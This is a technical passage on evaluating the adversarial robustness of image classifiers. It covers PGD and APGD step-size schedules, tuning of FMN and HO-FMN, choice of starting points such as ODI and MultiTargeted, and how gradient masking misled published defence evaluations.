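PGD can't move a pixel by more than nα in n steps of size α. Ten steps of 0.001 therefore use at most a third of a budget of ε = 0.03. A random starting point makes this worse, because a pixel may start at one end of its permitted range and have to reach the other, a distance of 2ε. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of 0.25ε, enough to cross the range two and a half times, and describes this as consistent with common practice.

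Steps that are too short can make PGD weaker than a one-step attack. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that, against classifiers of network traffic, PGD with a step of 0.01 did worse than the fast gradient sign method, became stronger as the step grew, and overtook it at 0.05. The paper describes this as specific to standardised tabular data. But the limit of nα on how far PGD can move an input applies to images too, so it is worth checking in any PGD evaluation.

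Long steps let PGD cross the ball quickly but keep it from converging on a point inside. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel changes by 0.013, and PGD starts from the clean image with a step of 0.01. The change then alternates between 0.01 and 0.02 for as long as the attack runs. A step of 2ε takes a pixel from anywhere in its range to one end or past it. After the projection, every pixel with a nonzero gradient has therefore changed by exactly +ε or −ε (unless it hits black or white first), so the attack only tries the corners of the ball.

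A decaying step size combines long early steps with short late ones. FMN and DDN use a decay schedule fixed in advance, so the step shrinks at the same rate whether or not the attack is making progress.

### APGD's checkpoints

Croce and Hein designed APGD so that the step size depends on progress. It starts at 2ε. At certain checkpoints, APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

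- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step, the attack continues from the best point it has found, because a more local search should be around the best candidate.

The second condition is meant to catch cycles. The loss may repeatedly rise for three steps and fall back to its old value on the fourth. Then 75% of the steps are successful and the first condition never applies, although the attack makes no progress.

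The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the run. Each interval after that is shorter than the one before by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 steps, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Between steps 22 and 41, at least 15 of the 19 steps must raise the loss for the step size to stay the same. If APGD halves the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints, the step size falls from 2ε to ε/64.

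APGD also uses momentum. Each new point combines 75% of the usual projected step with 25% of the previous movement, which steadies the attack while the steps are long. All these numbers are fixed, so apart from the loss, the user chooses only the number of steps. The rule is still in use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it with the same starting step of 2ε and halving at checkpoints.

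Croce and Hein compared the rule with PGD on the same 43 models, running PGD with and without momentum and with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. The best fixed setting overall was ε/4 with momentum.

| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD | Models on which APGD beat all six PGD versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
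| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The percentages are average robust accuracies, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Replacing cross-entropy lowered them by four to five and a half points, and replacing the fixed step lowered them by one or two points. A sensible fixed step is therefore only slightly worse on average, though it does badly on some models.

APGD lost mainly on models where the extreme step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein attribute this to gradient masking. If the gradient near the image is useless, it makes sense that large jumps find more adversarial examples than a careful local search, and that shortening the steps when progress stalls is counterproductive.

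### Rescaling the gradient

Most attacks discard the length of the gradient, because it can vary by orders of magnitude during a run. The method of discarding it should fit the norm. Suppose the gradient for three pixels is (0.9, 0.1, −0.01). Dividing by its ℓ2 length gives about (0.99, 0.11, −0.01), so the third pixel hardly moves. This leaves most of the ℓ∞ budget unused, because the best ℓ∞ step moves every pixel by the full amount, as with the linear classifier. Taking the sign, which gives (1, 1, −1), therefore works better in ℓ∞. The best ℓ1 step moves only the first pixel.

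Rescaling can't fix a wrong gradient. If every entry of the gradient is zero, there is no direction to rescale. If an entry is nonzero only because of a rounding error, a step that uses the gradient's sign still moves that pixel as far as any other.

### How many steps are enough

The number of steps in a PGD evaluation is a poor indication of its strength. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four robust models, with seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss usually stopped improving after a few steps. It kept rising for longer only when the step size was extremely small, and even then it did not end up higher. APGD reached a higher loss than PGD for every number of steps tested, from 25 to 1,000, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. When given more steps, APGD improved more slowly at first but ended at a better value, because it kept the step size large for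 longer.

The number of steps an attack needs also depends on the model. Pintor and colleagues measured how many forward passes each attack took to get within 10% of the median distance it reached after 1,000 passes. In ℓ2, FMN needed 7 passes on one CIFAR-10 model and 190 on a robust MNIST model. In ℓ1, it needed 21 on an undefended MNIST model and 631 on the robust one.

These figures compare each attack with its own final result, so an attack that quickly gets stuck at too large a distance looks fast. They also come from runs planned for 1,000 passes, in which the step size was still large after 20. An FMN run planned for 20 steps would shrink its steps much sooner and might give a different result. APGD's schedule also depends on the planned number of steps, with the first checkpoint at step 22 in a run of 100 steps and at step 9 in a run of 40.

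Saving computation is still a reason to shorten runs. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) evaluated a new defence with a reduced version of AutoAttack, cutting the steps from 100 to 40, leaving out FAB, and using a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang argues that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed within a few steps and that more steps rarely break the others. Wang concedes that the reduced attack misses some borderline images, and estimates that the resulting robust accuracies are about 0.5% above those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models.

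Wang argues that this doesn't affect his comparisons because he evaluated all models in the same way. That would be true if every model had the same share of borderline images, but Tjeng and colleagues' exact results show that the images PGD misses lie just inside the budget, and models can differ in how many they have there. The objection is minor for most of his results, where the defence gained 1.5 to 5.6 points. But the smallest gain, on one CIFAR-100 model, was 0.4 points, or about ten images out of 2,500, which is no larger than the error he concedes.

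### One setting for all inputs

In the 2021 paper that introduced FMN, Pintor and colleagues tested how much it matters to tune an attack for each image. They attacked seven models, using 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran every attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points, and gave each run at least 1,000 forward passes. They reported results both for the best run on each image and for the single setting that worked best across the whole dataset.

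The table shows the median distances on the robust MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues. In each cell, the first number is for settings chosen per image and the second for a single setting.

| Attack | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | not tested | not tested | 4.22 → 5.15 | not tested |
| DDN | not defined | not defined | 1.71 → 2.01 | not defined |
| FAB | not defined | 3.08 → 225.7 | 1.36 → 1.59 | 0.337 → 0.365 |
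| BB | 8 → 152 | 5.81 → 49.83 | 1.34 → 1.82 | 0.330 → 0.336 |
| FMN | 9 → 33 | 2.95 → 4.18 | 1.23 → 1.42 | 0.339 → 0.357 |

In ℓ0 and ℓ1, the choice of settings can matter more than the choice of attack. BB needs to change one pixel fewer than FMN when the settings are chosen for each image, but 119 more when a single setting is used for all images. Someone who ran BB only with the single setting would conclude that the model withstands changes to more than a hundred pixels.

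Using a single setting harms FMN less than its rivals here, but its ℓ0 median still grows to more than three and a half times its former value, and its ℓ1 median grows by 42%. BB does better than FMN in ℓ∞ with either kind of setting. On another robust MNIST model, DDN had a lower ℓ2 median than FMN, both with per-image settings (0.79 against 0.94) and with a single one (1.15 against 1.56). Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the clean images hinder FMN on such models.

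The comparison also overstates what tuning achieves, because choosing settings per image means keeping the best of many runs. Even an attack whose settings have no effect would look very sensitive to them. If each run on an image finds a distance of 1 or 2 with equal probability, a single run leaves half the images at 2, while the best of twelve runs leaves only one in 4,096 there.

In the real experiment, FMN's twelve runs combined six settings with two starting points, the clean image and a misclassified one, and BB's twelve combined four settings with three starting points. The rise from 8 to 152 therefore reflects both tuning and restarts. To separate them, one would have to compare twelve runs of a single setting from different starting points with runs of twelve settings from the same starting point. In the per-image figures, a median "at 1,000 queries" actually takes about 12,000 forward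 passes per image.

A smaller comparison in the same paper shows how the settings tried can decide the outcome. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD on two ImageNet models, choosing each attack's step size on 20 images. In ℓ∞, with a budget of 0.0004, FMN succeeded on 55.2% of the images for one model and PGD on 51.0%, while both reached 49.0% on the other. The smallest step they tried for PGD was 0.001. If that is an absolute size, it is 2.5 times the budget, so PGD could only move between corners of the ball, and including smaller steps might have closed the gap.

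### HO-FMN: searching for the settings

A program can search for good settings. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (Floris, Mura and colleagues, 2023) introduced HO-FMN, which does this for FMN in ℓ∞. HO-FMN also makes the loss, the optimiser and the scheduler (the rule that changes the step size during the run) interchangeable. For each combination, a search algorithm called CFO proposes values such as the first step size and the momentum, and a second program, ASHA, manages the trials.

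The search tuned the attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images for each of nine robust models. At a budget of 8/255, the configurations with the margin loss gave average robust accuracies of 64% to 68%. Those with cross-entropy gave 83% to 96%, even though the search had tuned each one separately, including its step size. With 100 images, the standard error for one model is about five points, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the losses is much too large to be chance.

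Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, extended the work. They added the DLR loss, replaced the ℓ2 rescaling of the gradient with its sign, and dropped FMN's first estimate of the radius, which had saved some queries early on without changing the final result much. Three losses and four combinations of optimiser and scheduler make twelve configurations. For each one, Bayesian optimisation looks for good values:

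1. Run FMN with eight settings spread over the search space, and record the median distance for each.
2. Fit a statistical model, a Gaussian process, which predicts the median distance for untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Run FMN with the setting that promises the largest improvement. This can be one with a good prediction or one about which the model is still very uncertain.
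4. Update the model and repeat until there have been 32 trials.

One trial ran FMN for 200 steps on 128 images and took about 7.5 seconds on a single graphics card. The whole search took 263 seconds per configuration, of which 23 went to choosing which settings to try and the rest to running the trials. At that rate, all twelve configurations take about 53 minutes per model. This takes much less computation than choosing settings per image, because the search runs once and the attack then runs once on each test image.

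Mura and colleagues tested the configuration that ranked first in tuning on 1,000 other images for each of nine CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models. It lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points more than FMN at default settings on CIFAR-10, and by 1.9 to 2.6 points more on ImageNet. The default settings had therefore made all twelve models look more robust than they were.

The advantage over APGD is less clear. Mura and colleagues ran APGD with cross-entropy and with DLR, and report that HO-FMN beats both on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models. But that count uses the best of three HO-FMN configurations, as measured on the test images. The configuration ranked first in tuning beat the better APGD run on four models, tied on one and lost on four. On all three ImageNet models, it beat APGD by bringing robust accuracy 0.5 to 1.1 points lower.

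HO-FMN gives the whole robustness curve in one run. On a batch of 128 images, the tuned attack took about 5 seconds and found a median distance of 0.053. A five-step binary search with APGD took 18 to 20 seconds and found 0.054, a difference smaller than the binary search could resolve. The time saved makes up for the tuning search for one configuration after about 20 such batches, or 2,500 images.

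Plain gradient descent with DLR and a cosine schedule was among the top three settings on all nine CIFAR-10 models and came first on six. This combination is nearly the original FMN with a different loss. Mura and colleagues think DLR helps because its gradient varies less in scale between models, which makes the step size easier to choose. Cross-entropy did far better than in 2023, coming within 0.4% of the best median distance on one model, but too much changed between the two papers to tell why.

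On two CIFAR-10 models, the best configuration used the smallest step size the search allowed, and on one ImageNet model it used the largest, so better values may lie outside the range searched.

Whether tuned settings carry over to a new model remains open. Mura and colleagues say that the best settings can change between models and that one has to repeat the search for each. For gradient descent with DLR and a cosine schedule, the best step size on the CIFAR-10 models ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. This tenfold range doesn't prove that the settings fail to transfer, because the median distance might hardly change within it. Both papers tested tuned settings on new images for the same model, but neither reports running one model's settings on another, which would settle the question.

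## Choosing where the attack starts

A gradient attack only improves on its current point, so even with good settings it tends to end at whichever part of the decision boundary its starting point leads to. A much nearer part may exist elsewhere. Pintor and colleagues show an image of a ship that most ℓ2 attacks made the model classify as an airplane, while FMN used a much smaller perturbation to make the model classify it as a dog.

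Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, use an input with one coordinate to illustrate the problem. In a numerical version of their example, the attack may change the input by any δ between −1 and 1. The true class's logit exceeds class A's by 1 − 0.8δ and class B's by 1 + 1.2δ.

| δ | Lead over A | Lead over B | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
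| −1 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

If PGD starts to the right of zero, A is the stronger rival, so the attack moves right and stops at δ = 1, where the model is still correct. If it starts to the left, it moves towards B and finds an error at δ = −1. A random start therefore succeeds half the time, no matter how many steps the attack takes.

The gradient at the clean input can also be useless, as it is for the robust MNIST models that have flat regions and noisy gradients around the clean images.

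### The options and their costs

Starting from the clean input takes no extra computation, and a minimum-norm attack begins with a perturbation of size zero. But a deterministic attack with the same settings returns the same result every time, so repeating it is pointless. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) instead started PGD from the clean image and changed the loss during the run, with each new loss continuing from the point the previous one had reached. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 points on average compared with single-loss runs, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39 points.

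Starting from a random point near the clean input also takes no extra queries. A fixed-budget attack usually draws this point from the ball of radius ε, but a minimum-norm attack has no preset ε, so the user has to choose a radius.

Random noise hardly changes the model's logits, though. For example, a linear score for a CIFAR-10 image might have 3,072 weights of +1 or −1, one for each value in the image. If noise changes each value by a random amount between −ε and ε, the score typically changes by about 32ε. A deliberate perturbation within the same limits can change it by 3,072ε, almost a hundred times as much. Random starts therefore have nearly the same logits even though they are far apart in pixel space. They can still change the outcome when two rivals are about equally strong, as in the example above.

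A misclassified input gives a minimum-norm attack an adversarial example before its first step, so the attack can't come back empty-handed. In an untargeted attack, this can be an image from another class, as long as the model doesn't assign it to the true class. FMN first brings it closer by searching for the smallest radius ε at which

L(x + Π_ε(x_init − x), y) < 0

Here x_init is the misclassified input, and Π_ε is FMN's usual projection onto the ball of radius ε, applied to the difference between the two images.

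FMN does this with a ten-step binary search. Each step takes one forward pass and halves the remaining interval, so ten steps locate an ℓ∞ radius to within 0.001. These ten passes are negligible next to the 2,000 queries of a 1,000-step run.

But binary search finds only one crossing of the boundary. Suppose the model errs at radii between 0.3 and 0.4 and again above 0.7. A search between 0 and 1 tries 0.5 first, where the model is correct, so it then checks only larger radii and ends at 0.7. The attack that follows can move closer, but the class it starts near depends on the image the user chose.

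The choice of starting image may also have affected published comparisons. Brendel and colleagues started their attack (BB) from the nearest image that the model assigned to another class. In their comparison, Pintor and colleagues started BB from randomly chosen images of other classes. BB might have done better there if it had started from the images Brendel and colleagues used.

Targeted runs keep the same starting point but change the direction of the attack. In the example with A and B, a run that targets B moves left from any starting point and always finds the error. This requires one run per wrong class, or nine for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet, unless the attack targets only the classes with the highest logits.

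### What restarts can achieve

If one run reaches the nearest boundary with probability p, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Runs | p = 0.2 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 67% | 5% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |
| 20 | 99% | 18% |

Restarts work very well at p = 0.2 and badly at p = 0.01, where a 95% chance of success takes about 300 runs.

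The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. For a given image, runs with separately drawn random starts are independent, but runs from the same clean input with slightly different step sizes usually aren't, because they tend to follow similar paths. If twenty runs consist of ten pairs, and both runs in each pair always end at the same place, the chance of success at p = 0.2 is the same as for ten independent runs, which is 89% instead of 99%.

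A more common mistake is to use one average p for a whole test set. Suppose p is 0.39 for half of the images and 0.01 for the other half. After twenty runs, the attack finds the nearest boundary for nearly all images in the first half but only 18% in the second, or 59% overall. Using the average p of 0.2 in the formula gives 99%. If p is zero for some images, more restarts won't help with them.

Gowal and colleagues saw this pattern on four CIFAR-10 models, where PGD stopped improving even with more restarts. They suggest that for some images, a random start has only a low probability of leading to an error. This happens in a second version of their one-coordinate example, where the region from which the attack reaches B is so small that at least one of two random starts succeeds with a probability of only 25%, or p = 0.13 per run.

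Repeated failure is also weak evidence that p is zero. If p is 0.14, there is about a 5% chance that all twenty runs will fail. Twenty failures therefore rule out only values of p above roughly 0.14, at the 95% confidence level.

With a fixed number of queries, more restarts mean fewer steps per run. For example, 1,000 steps can be split into five runs of 200 or twenty runs of 50. If each long run succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 67%. The twenty short runs do better only if each succeeds with a probability above about 5.4%. If p drops to 0.02 for the short runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 33%.

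Gowal and colleagues call this trade-off unclear when computation is limited. Their rule of thumb is to tune the optimiser, loss and step size with a single run, then add as many restarts as computation allows. This makes sense as long as that run is long enough to converge. Minimum-norm attacks need particular care because a run can find an error early and still need many steps to shrink the perturbation.

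### Targeting every class

Gowal and colleagues proposed MultiTargeted, which picks a different wrong class at each restart and replaces the margin loss with the logit gap to that class. The attack is still untargeted overall, because misclassification as any wrong class counts as a success.

They proved that this always finds the best perturbation if the logits are linear within the permitted region, the region is convex, and there is at least one run for each wrong class. The gap to a single class is then also linear, so it has no local optimum where the attack could get stuck. The same argument applies to minimum-norm attacks. In the earlier two-class example, a run that targeted B would have found the boundary at 0.5 instead of 2.

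To see how often the traps matter, Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. PGD with two random starts found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but succeeded in 92.39% of cases when only one was. With more classes, its success rate fell as fewer wrong classes were reachable. Robust models tend to have few reachable wrong classes, so PGD is least reliable on them.

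Real networks aren't linear, so Gowal and colleagues also compared the two approaches on published models. Both attacks had the same maximum number of gradient steps per image. The researchers tuned PGD's optimiser, loss and step size but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed.

| Model | Gradient steps per image | Robust accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy under MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
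| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |

MultiTargeted did better than PGD on both CIFAR-10 models. More computation would hardly have helped PGD. On the first model, increasing PGD from 200 steps per image to 180,000 lowered the model's measured robust accuracy by only 0.67 points, from 45.18% to 44.51%. Gowal and colleagues also report that MultiTargeted with one run per class beat PGD with hundreds of restarts.

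On MNIST, PGD did slightly better than MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues measured how much the logits' gradients vary around an image and found that the CIFAR-10 models are almost linear there, but the MNIST model is not. For a less linear model, even the gap to a single class has local optima, so using the runs for many random starts can work better than dividing them among nine targets. Keeping the best result from PGD, MultiTargeted and a mixture of the two lowered accuracy on MNIST to 88.18%, only 0.03 points below PGD alone.

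### Starts that spread the logits

If random noise in the pixels hardly changes the logits, one can choose the starting points by their logits instead. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, introduced output-diversified initialisation (ODI) for this purpose. Each restart works as follows:

1. Draw a random point in the permitted ball.
2. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class.
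3. Compute the gradient of the weighted sum of the logits.
4. Take a step of size ε along the sign of this gradient and project the result back into the ball.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 once, and start the attack from the resulting point.

A targeted run gives the target class a weight of 1, the true class −1 and all others 0. ODI takes two steps using a random mixture of weights, and then the attack switches to its usual loss. These steps take about as much computation as two PGD steps.

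Tashiro and colleagues measured the spread of the starting points on a robust CIFAR-10 model, using 100 images and ten starts for each. The average distance between the logits of two starts was 0.38 for random noise and 6.41 for ODI. Taking two ordinary PGD steps after the noise raised the noise figure only to 0.43, so ODI's larger spread comes from its random directions, not just from taking two steps.

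They then tested ODI on robust models with PGD in ℓ∞ and the Carlini and Wagner attack (CW) in ℓ2. They ran PGD with 20 restarts, using the same total number of steps for both kinds of start, and CW with 10 restarts.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy under PGD, random starts | Robust accuracy under PGD, ODI | CW distance, random starts | CW distance, ODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% | 2.27 | 2.25 |
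| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% | 1.58 | 1.32 |

ODI improved all six results, but the effect ranged from almost nothing on MNIST to a 16% smaller distance on ImageNet. Tashiro and colleagues suspect that ODI helps more when a network has more nonlinear layers between the pixels and the logits. *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that ODI raised PGD's success rate on CIFAR-10 by 1.8%, similar to the 1.6 points here.

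The CIFAR-10 result took 400 gradient steps per image and is slightly better than the 44.51% that Gowal and colleagues reached on the same model with tuned PGD and 180,000 steps. With longer runs and a decaying step size, ODI reached 44.00% using 3,000 steps, compared with 44.03% for the mixture of MultiTargeted and PGD. Part of that last improvement comes from tuning rather than the starting points. Gowal and colleagues also didn't look for the smallest amount of computation that would have been enough, so the comparison shows only how much they used.

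ODI is meant for attacks with many restarts, and the case for using it is weak when there is time for only one run. Tashiro and colleagues note that its first run is sometimes worse than a run started from random noise, because a random direction can lead to a poor local optimum. ODI does better after several runs, when at least one of the directions is likely to be useful.

### Starts fitted to the model

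ODI draws its directions in the same way for every model. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined which of these directions had led to adversarial examples on 11 CIFAR-10 defences, and found biases that differed between models. The successful directions often lowered the true class's logit and raised that of the class the model ended up choosing, as one would expect. On some models, however, they tended to raise the true class's logit. Liu and colleagues suggest gradient masking as a possible reason. If the local gradient is misleading, first raising the true class's logit may take the attack to a place where the gradient is more useful.

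Adaptive Auto Attack uses random ODI directions in the first round and records the ones that succeed. In later rounds, it usually gives the true class's weight the sign that worked before. It sets the weight of one randomly chosen wrong class to 0.8 or −0.8, according to the sign recorded for that class, and keeps the other weights random.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the adaptive directions to check whether direction matters. They ran each version of the attack five times per image, with 30 steps per run. On seven of the 11 models, the adaptive directions lowered robust accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.18 points compared with ODI, and the reversed ones raised it by at most 0.37. Direction mattered much more on the other four. For the Interpolation defence, robust accuracy was 40.0% with adaptive directions, 42.5% with ODI's random ones and 55.5% with reversed ones.

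Adaptive Auto Attack also stops attacking images that look difficult. Before each round, it ranks the images by their current loss, drops a growing share of those furthest from being misclassified, and gives the rest more steps. Another experiment separates the effects of the two ideas. Each column in this table of robust accuracies adds one change to the previous column, and every version could use up to 500 steps per image.

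| Defence | PGD with random starts | ODI | Adaptive directions | Dropping difficult images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPE | 60.65% | 59.74% | 59.65% | 59.51% |
| Self-adaptive | 54.29% | 53.49% | 53.34% | 53.26% |
| OAAT | 51.5% | 51.13% | 51.09% | 51.00% |
| Feature Scatter | 52.98% | 38.56% | 37.92% | 36.75% |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing random noise with ODI. Each change makes less than one point of difference to robust accuracy on the first three models, but ODI alone lowers it by 14 points on Feature Scatter. The starting point seems to matter most on models that are hard to evaluate for other reasons, and someone testing a new defence doesn't know in advance whether it is one of them.

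Across nearly 50 models, Adaptive Auto Attack gave robust accuracies about 0.1 points lower than AutoAttack on average, with roughly a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. Part of this reduction comes from dropping some images early and counting them as robust after only a few attack steps. That can be a sensible use of a limited number of steps when estimating robust accuracy at one perturbation budget, but it doesn't suit a minimum-norm evaluation, which needs a good estimate of the smallest adversarial perturbation for every image.

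These designed starts don't seem to have become standard. Two 2026 evaluations, by Wang and by Scionis and colleagues, used AutoAttack in reduced or full form. The standard version of AutoAttack has no ODI but includes targeted runs of APGD and FAB, so the idea behind MultiTargeted is still in use. Scionis and colleagues' ensembles also divide their queries between restarts and targeted runs. Two evaluations are a small sample, but there is a practical reason to prefer targeted runs, which work with any attack that accepts a target and have no sampling rule to tune.

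### Do newer attacks need a misclassified start?

Pintor and colleagues say one advantage of FMN is that it doesn't need an adversarial starting point, that is, an input the model already misclassifies. FMN can indeed run without one, while BB can't. It's harder to tell whether FMN finds equally small perturbations from the clean input alone.

For the medians in their main tables, Pintor and colleagues take the better result for each image from FMN with a clean start and FMN with a misclassified start. The medians therefore don't show how well either start works alone, and neither do the appendix curves, which cover every model and norm. They also say that a misclassified start can greatly speed up convergence, but they don't give a figure for the difference.

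The comparison with PGD on ImageNet is better evidence for the claim, because FMN ran without a misclassified start and did at least as well as PGD in ℓ∞. But a perturbation budget of about a tenth of one brightness level was enough to make the models misclassify roughly half of the images. Such models have almost no robustness, so there is little reason to expect flat regions around their clean images. The result is therefore weak evidence about robust MNIST models, where flat regions cause trouble.

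Results for other attacks suggest that an attack doesn't always need a misclassified start to do well on difficult models. On the robust MNIST model where DDN beat FMN in ℓ2, DDN started only from the clean input, while FMN used both clean and misclassified starts. Something else must explain DDN's advantage, perhaps its constant rescaling, which immediately moves the perturbation away from the clean image. In ℓ0, σ-zero also starts from the clean input, and it beat an attack that needs a misclassified start.

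On the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues, BB slightly outperformed FMN in ℓ0 and ℓ∞, which suggests the opposite, though FMN did better in ℓ1 and ℓ2. To settle the question for FMN, someone would have to run it from each start separately, with the same settings and total number of queries, and report both medians. Until someone does, it is safer to include at least one misclassified start when evaluating a robust model, since the search that prepares it takes only ten forward passes.

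## Telling a failed attack from a robust model

If a tuned attack finds no adversarial example within the budget from any starting point, either none exists or the attack missed it. The measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases. A common cause of misses is gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't lead the attack to small adversarial perturbations. Better tuning sometimes solves this, but often the attack itself has to change.

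### How gradients become useless

Gradient masking often comes from a defence, a change to a model or its training that aims to make the model robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can ruin the gradients.

Shattered gradients come from an operation without a useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. A slight change to the pixel therefore usually leaves the encoding unchanged, so the gradient is zero and tuning the step size doesn't help. Numerical problems such as saturated cross-entropy can have the same result.

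Athalye and colleagues get around this with the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the model unchanged, but the backward pass replaces the problematic step with a similar smooth function. If the step hardly changes the image, as with JPEG compression, the attack can leave it out of the backward pass. The resulting gradient is approximate, so the attack often needs more steps.

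Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random changes each time the model runs, such as resizing the image or switching off some neurons. Suppose the true derivative for one pixel is 0.1 and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient then has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 100 gradients raises this to 84%, and averaging 400 raises it to 98%. This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and it multiplies the queries per step by the number of gradients averaged.

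Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence puts a long chain of computations before the classifier. PixelDefend, for example, first uses a generative model to clean up each image. The gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large as it passes back through this chain. PixelDefend reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which the BPDA attack reduced to 9%.

A rugged loss surface can also mislead an attack even if the gradient exists and the model isn't random. The k-winners-take-all defence (k-WTA) keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many units on or off. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that the loss stays roughly constant over a very small region and then jumps, so the gradient describes the loss only within that region.

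They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The attack didn't reliably raise the loss, and the errors it found seemed to occur by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at every step. After 100 of these steps, which took two million gradients per image, accuracy was 0% for a normally trained model instead of the claimed 13.1%, and 0.16% for an adversarially trained one instead of the claimed 50.0%.

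### Re-evaluations of published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust against an attacker with full access to the model, but none had a formal proof. Seven relied on shattered, stochastic, or vanishing or exploding gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two defences, which both used adversarial training, held up.

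A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was reported to reach 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30% with a stronger attack, while ordinary adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the model less robust. Because the model had also been trained against the weak attack, it never learned to resist a stronger one.

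Athalye and colleagues recommended testing every defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. Almost no papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless defeated all 13 defences they examined that year, using only known techniques, which shows that a paper can include an adaptive attack and still greatly overestimate robustness. They had chosen the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give the failure rate of defences in general.

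Many of these papers had reused an adaptive attack that worked on an earlier defence. For example, one defence adds noise to each image and rejects the image if the logits change too much. Its reported detection rate for adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 was 71.4%. It can detect PGD's examples because the model is unusually confident about them, and those from Carlini and Wagner's attack because they lie so close to the decision boundary that noise changes the predicted class.

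Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attack match the logits of an ordinary image from another class. The defence then detected only 17% of the examples, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. When they also averaged over the noise, it detected none. More steps of ordinary PGD wouldn't have evaded the defence, because even a perfect solution to PGD's optimisation problem has the high confidence that the defence detects. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, since each defence may need a different objective.

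### What each check can prove

Some checks can expose a weak attack before anyone designs a better one. Athalye and colleagues recommend several of those in this table.

| Check | Expected result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on perturbation size | The attack succeeds on every image | The attack gets stuck somewhere, possibly far outside the original budget |
| Add steps or restarts | Robust accuracy hardly changes | The earlier robust accuracy was too high |
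| Run a gradient-free attack, which uses only the model's outputs | It finds no errors that the gradient attack missed | The robust accuracy was too high, and the gradients may be misleading |
| Try a one-step attack or random perturbations | They do no better than the full attack | The full attack is getting stuck |
| Inspect every point the attack visited | The attack returned its best success | The attack threw away an adversarial example it had found |

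The first check works because, without a limit on the perturbation, the attack could replace the image with one from another class. Even an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, lets the attack turn every pixel medium grey, so all images can become the same grey square. The model gives this square a single label, so with ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy can't be above 10%.

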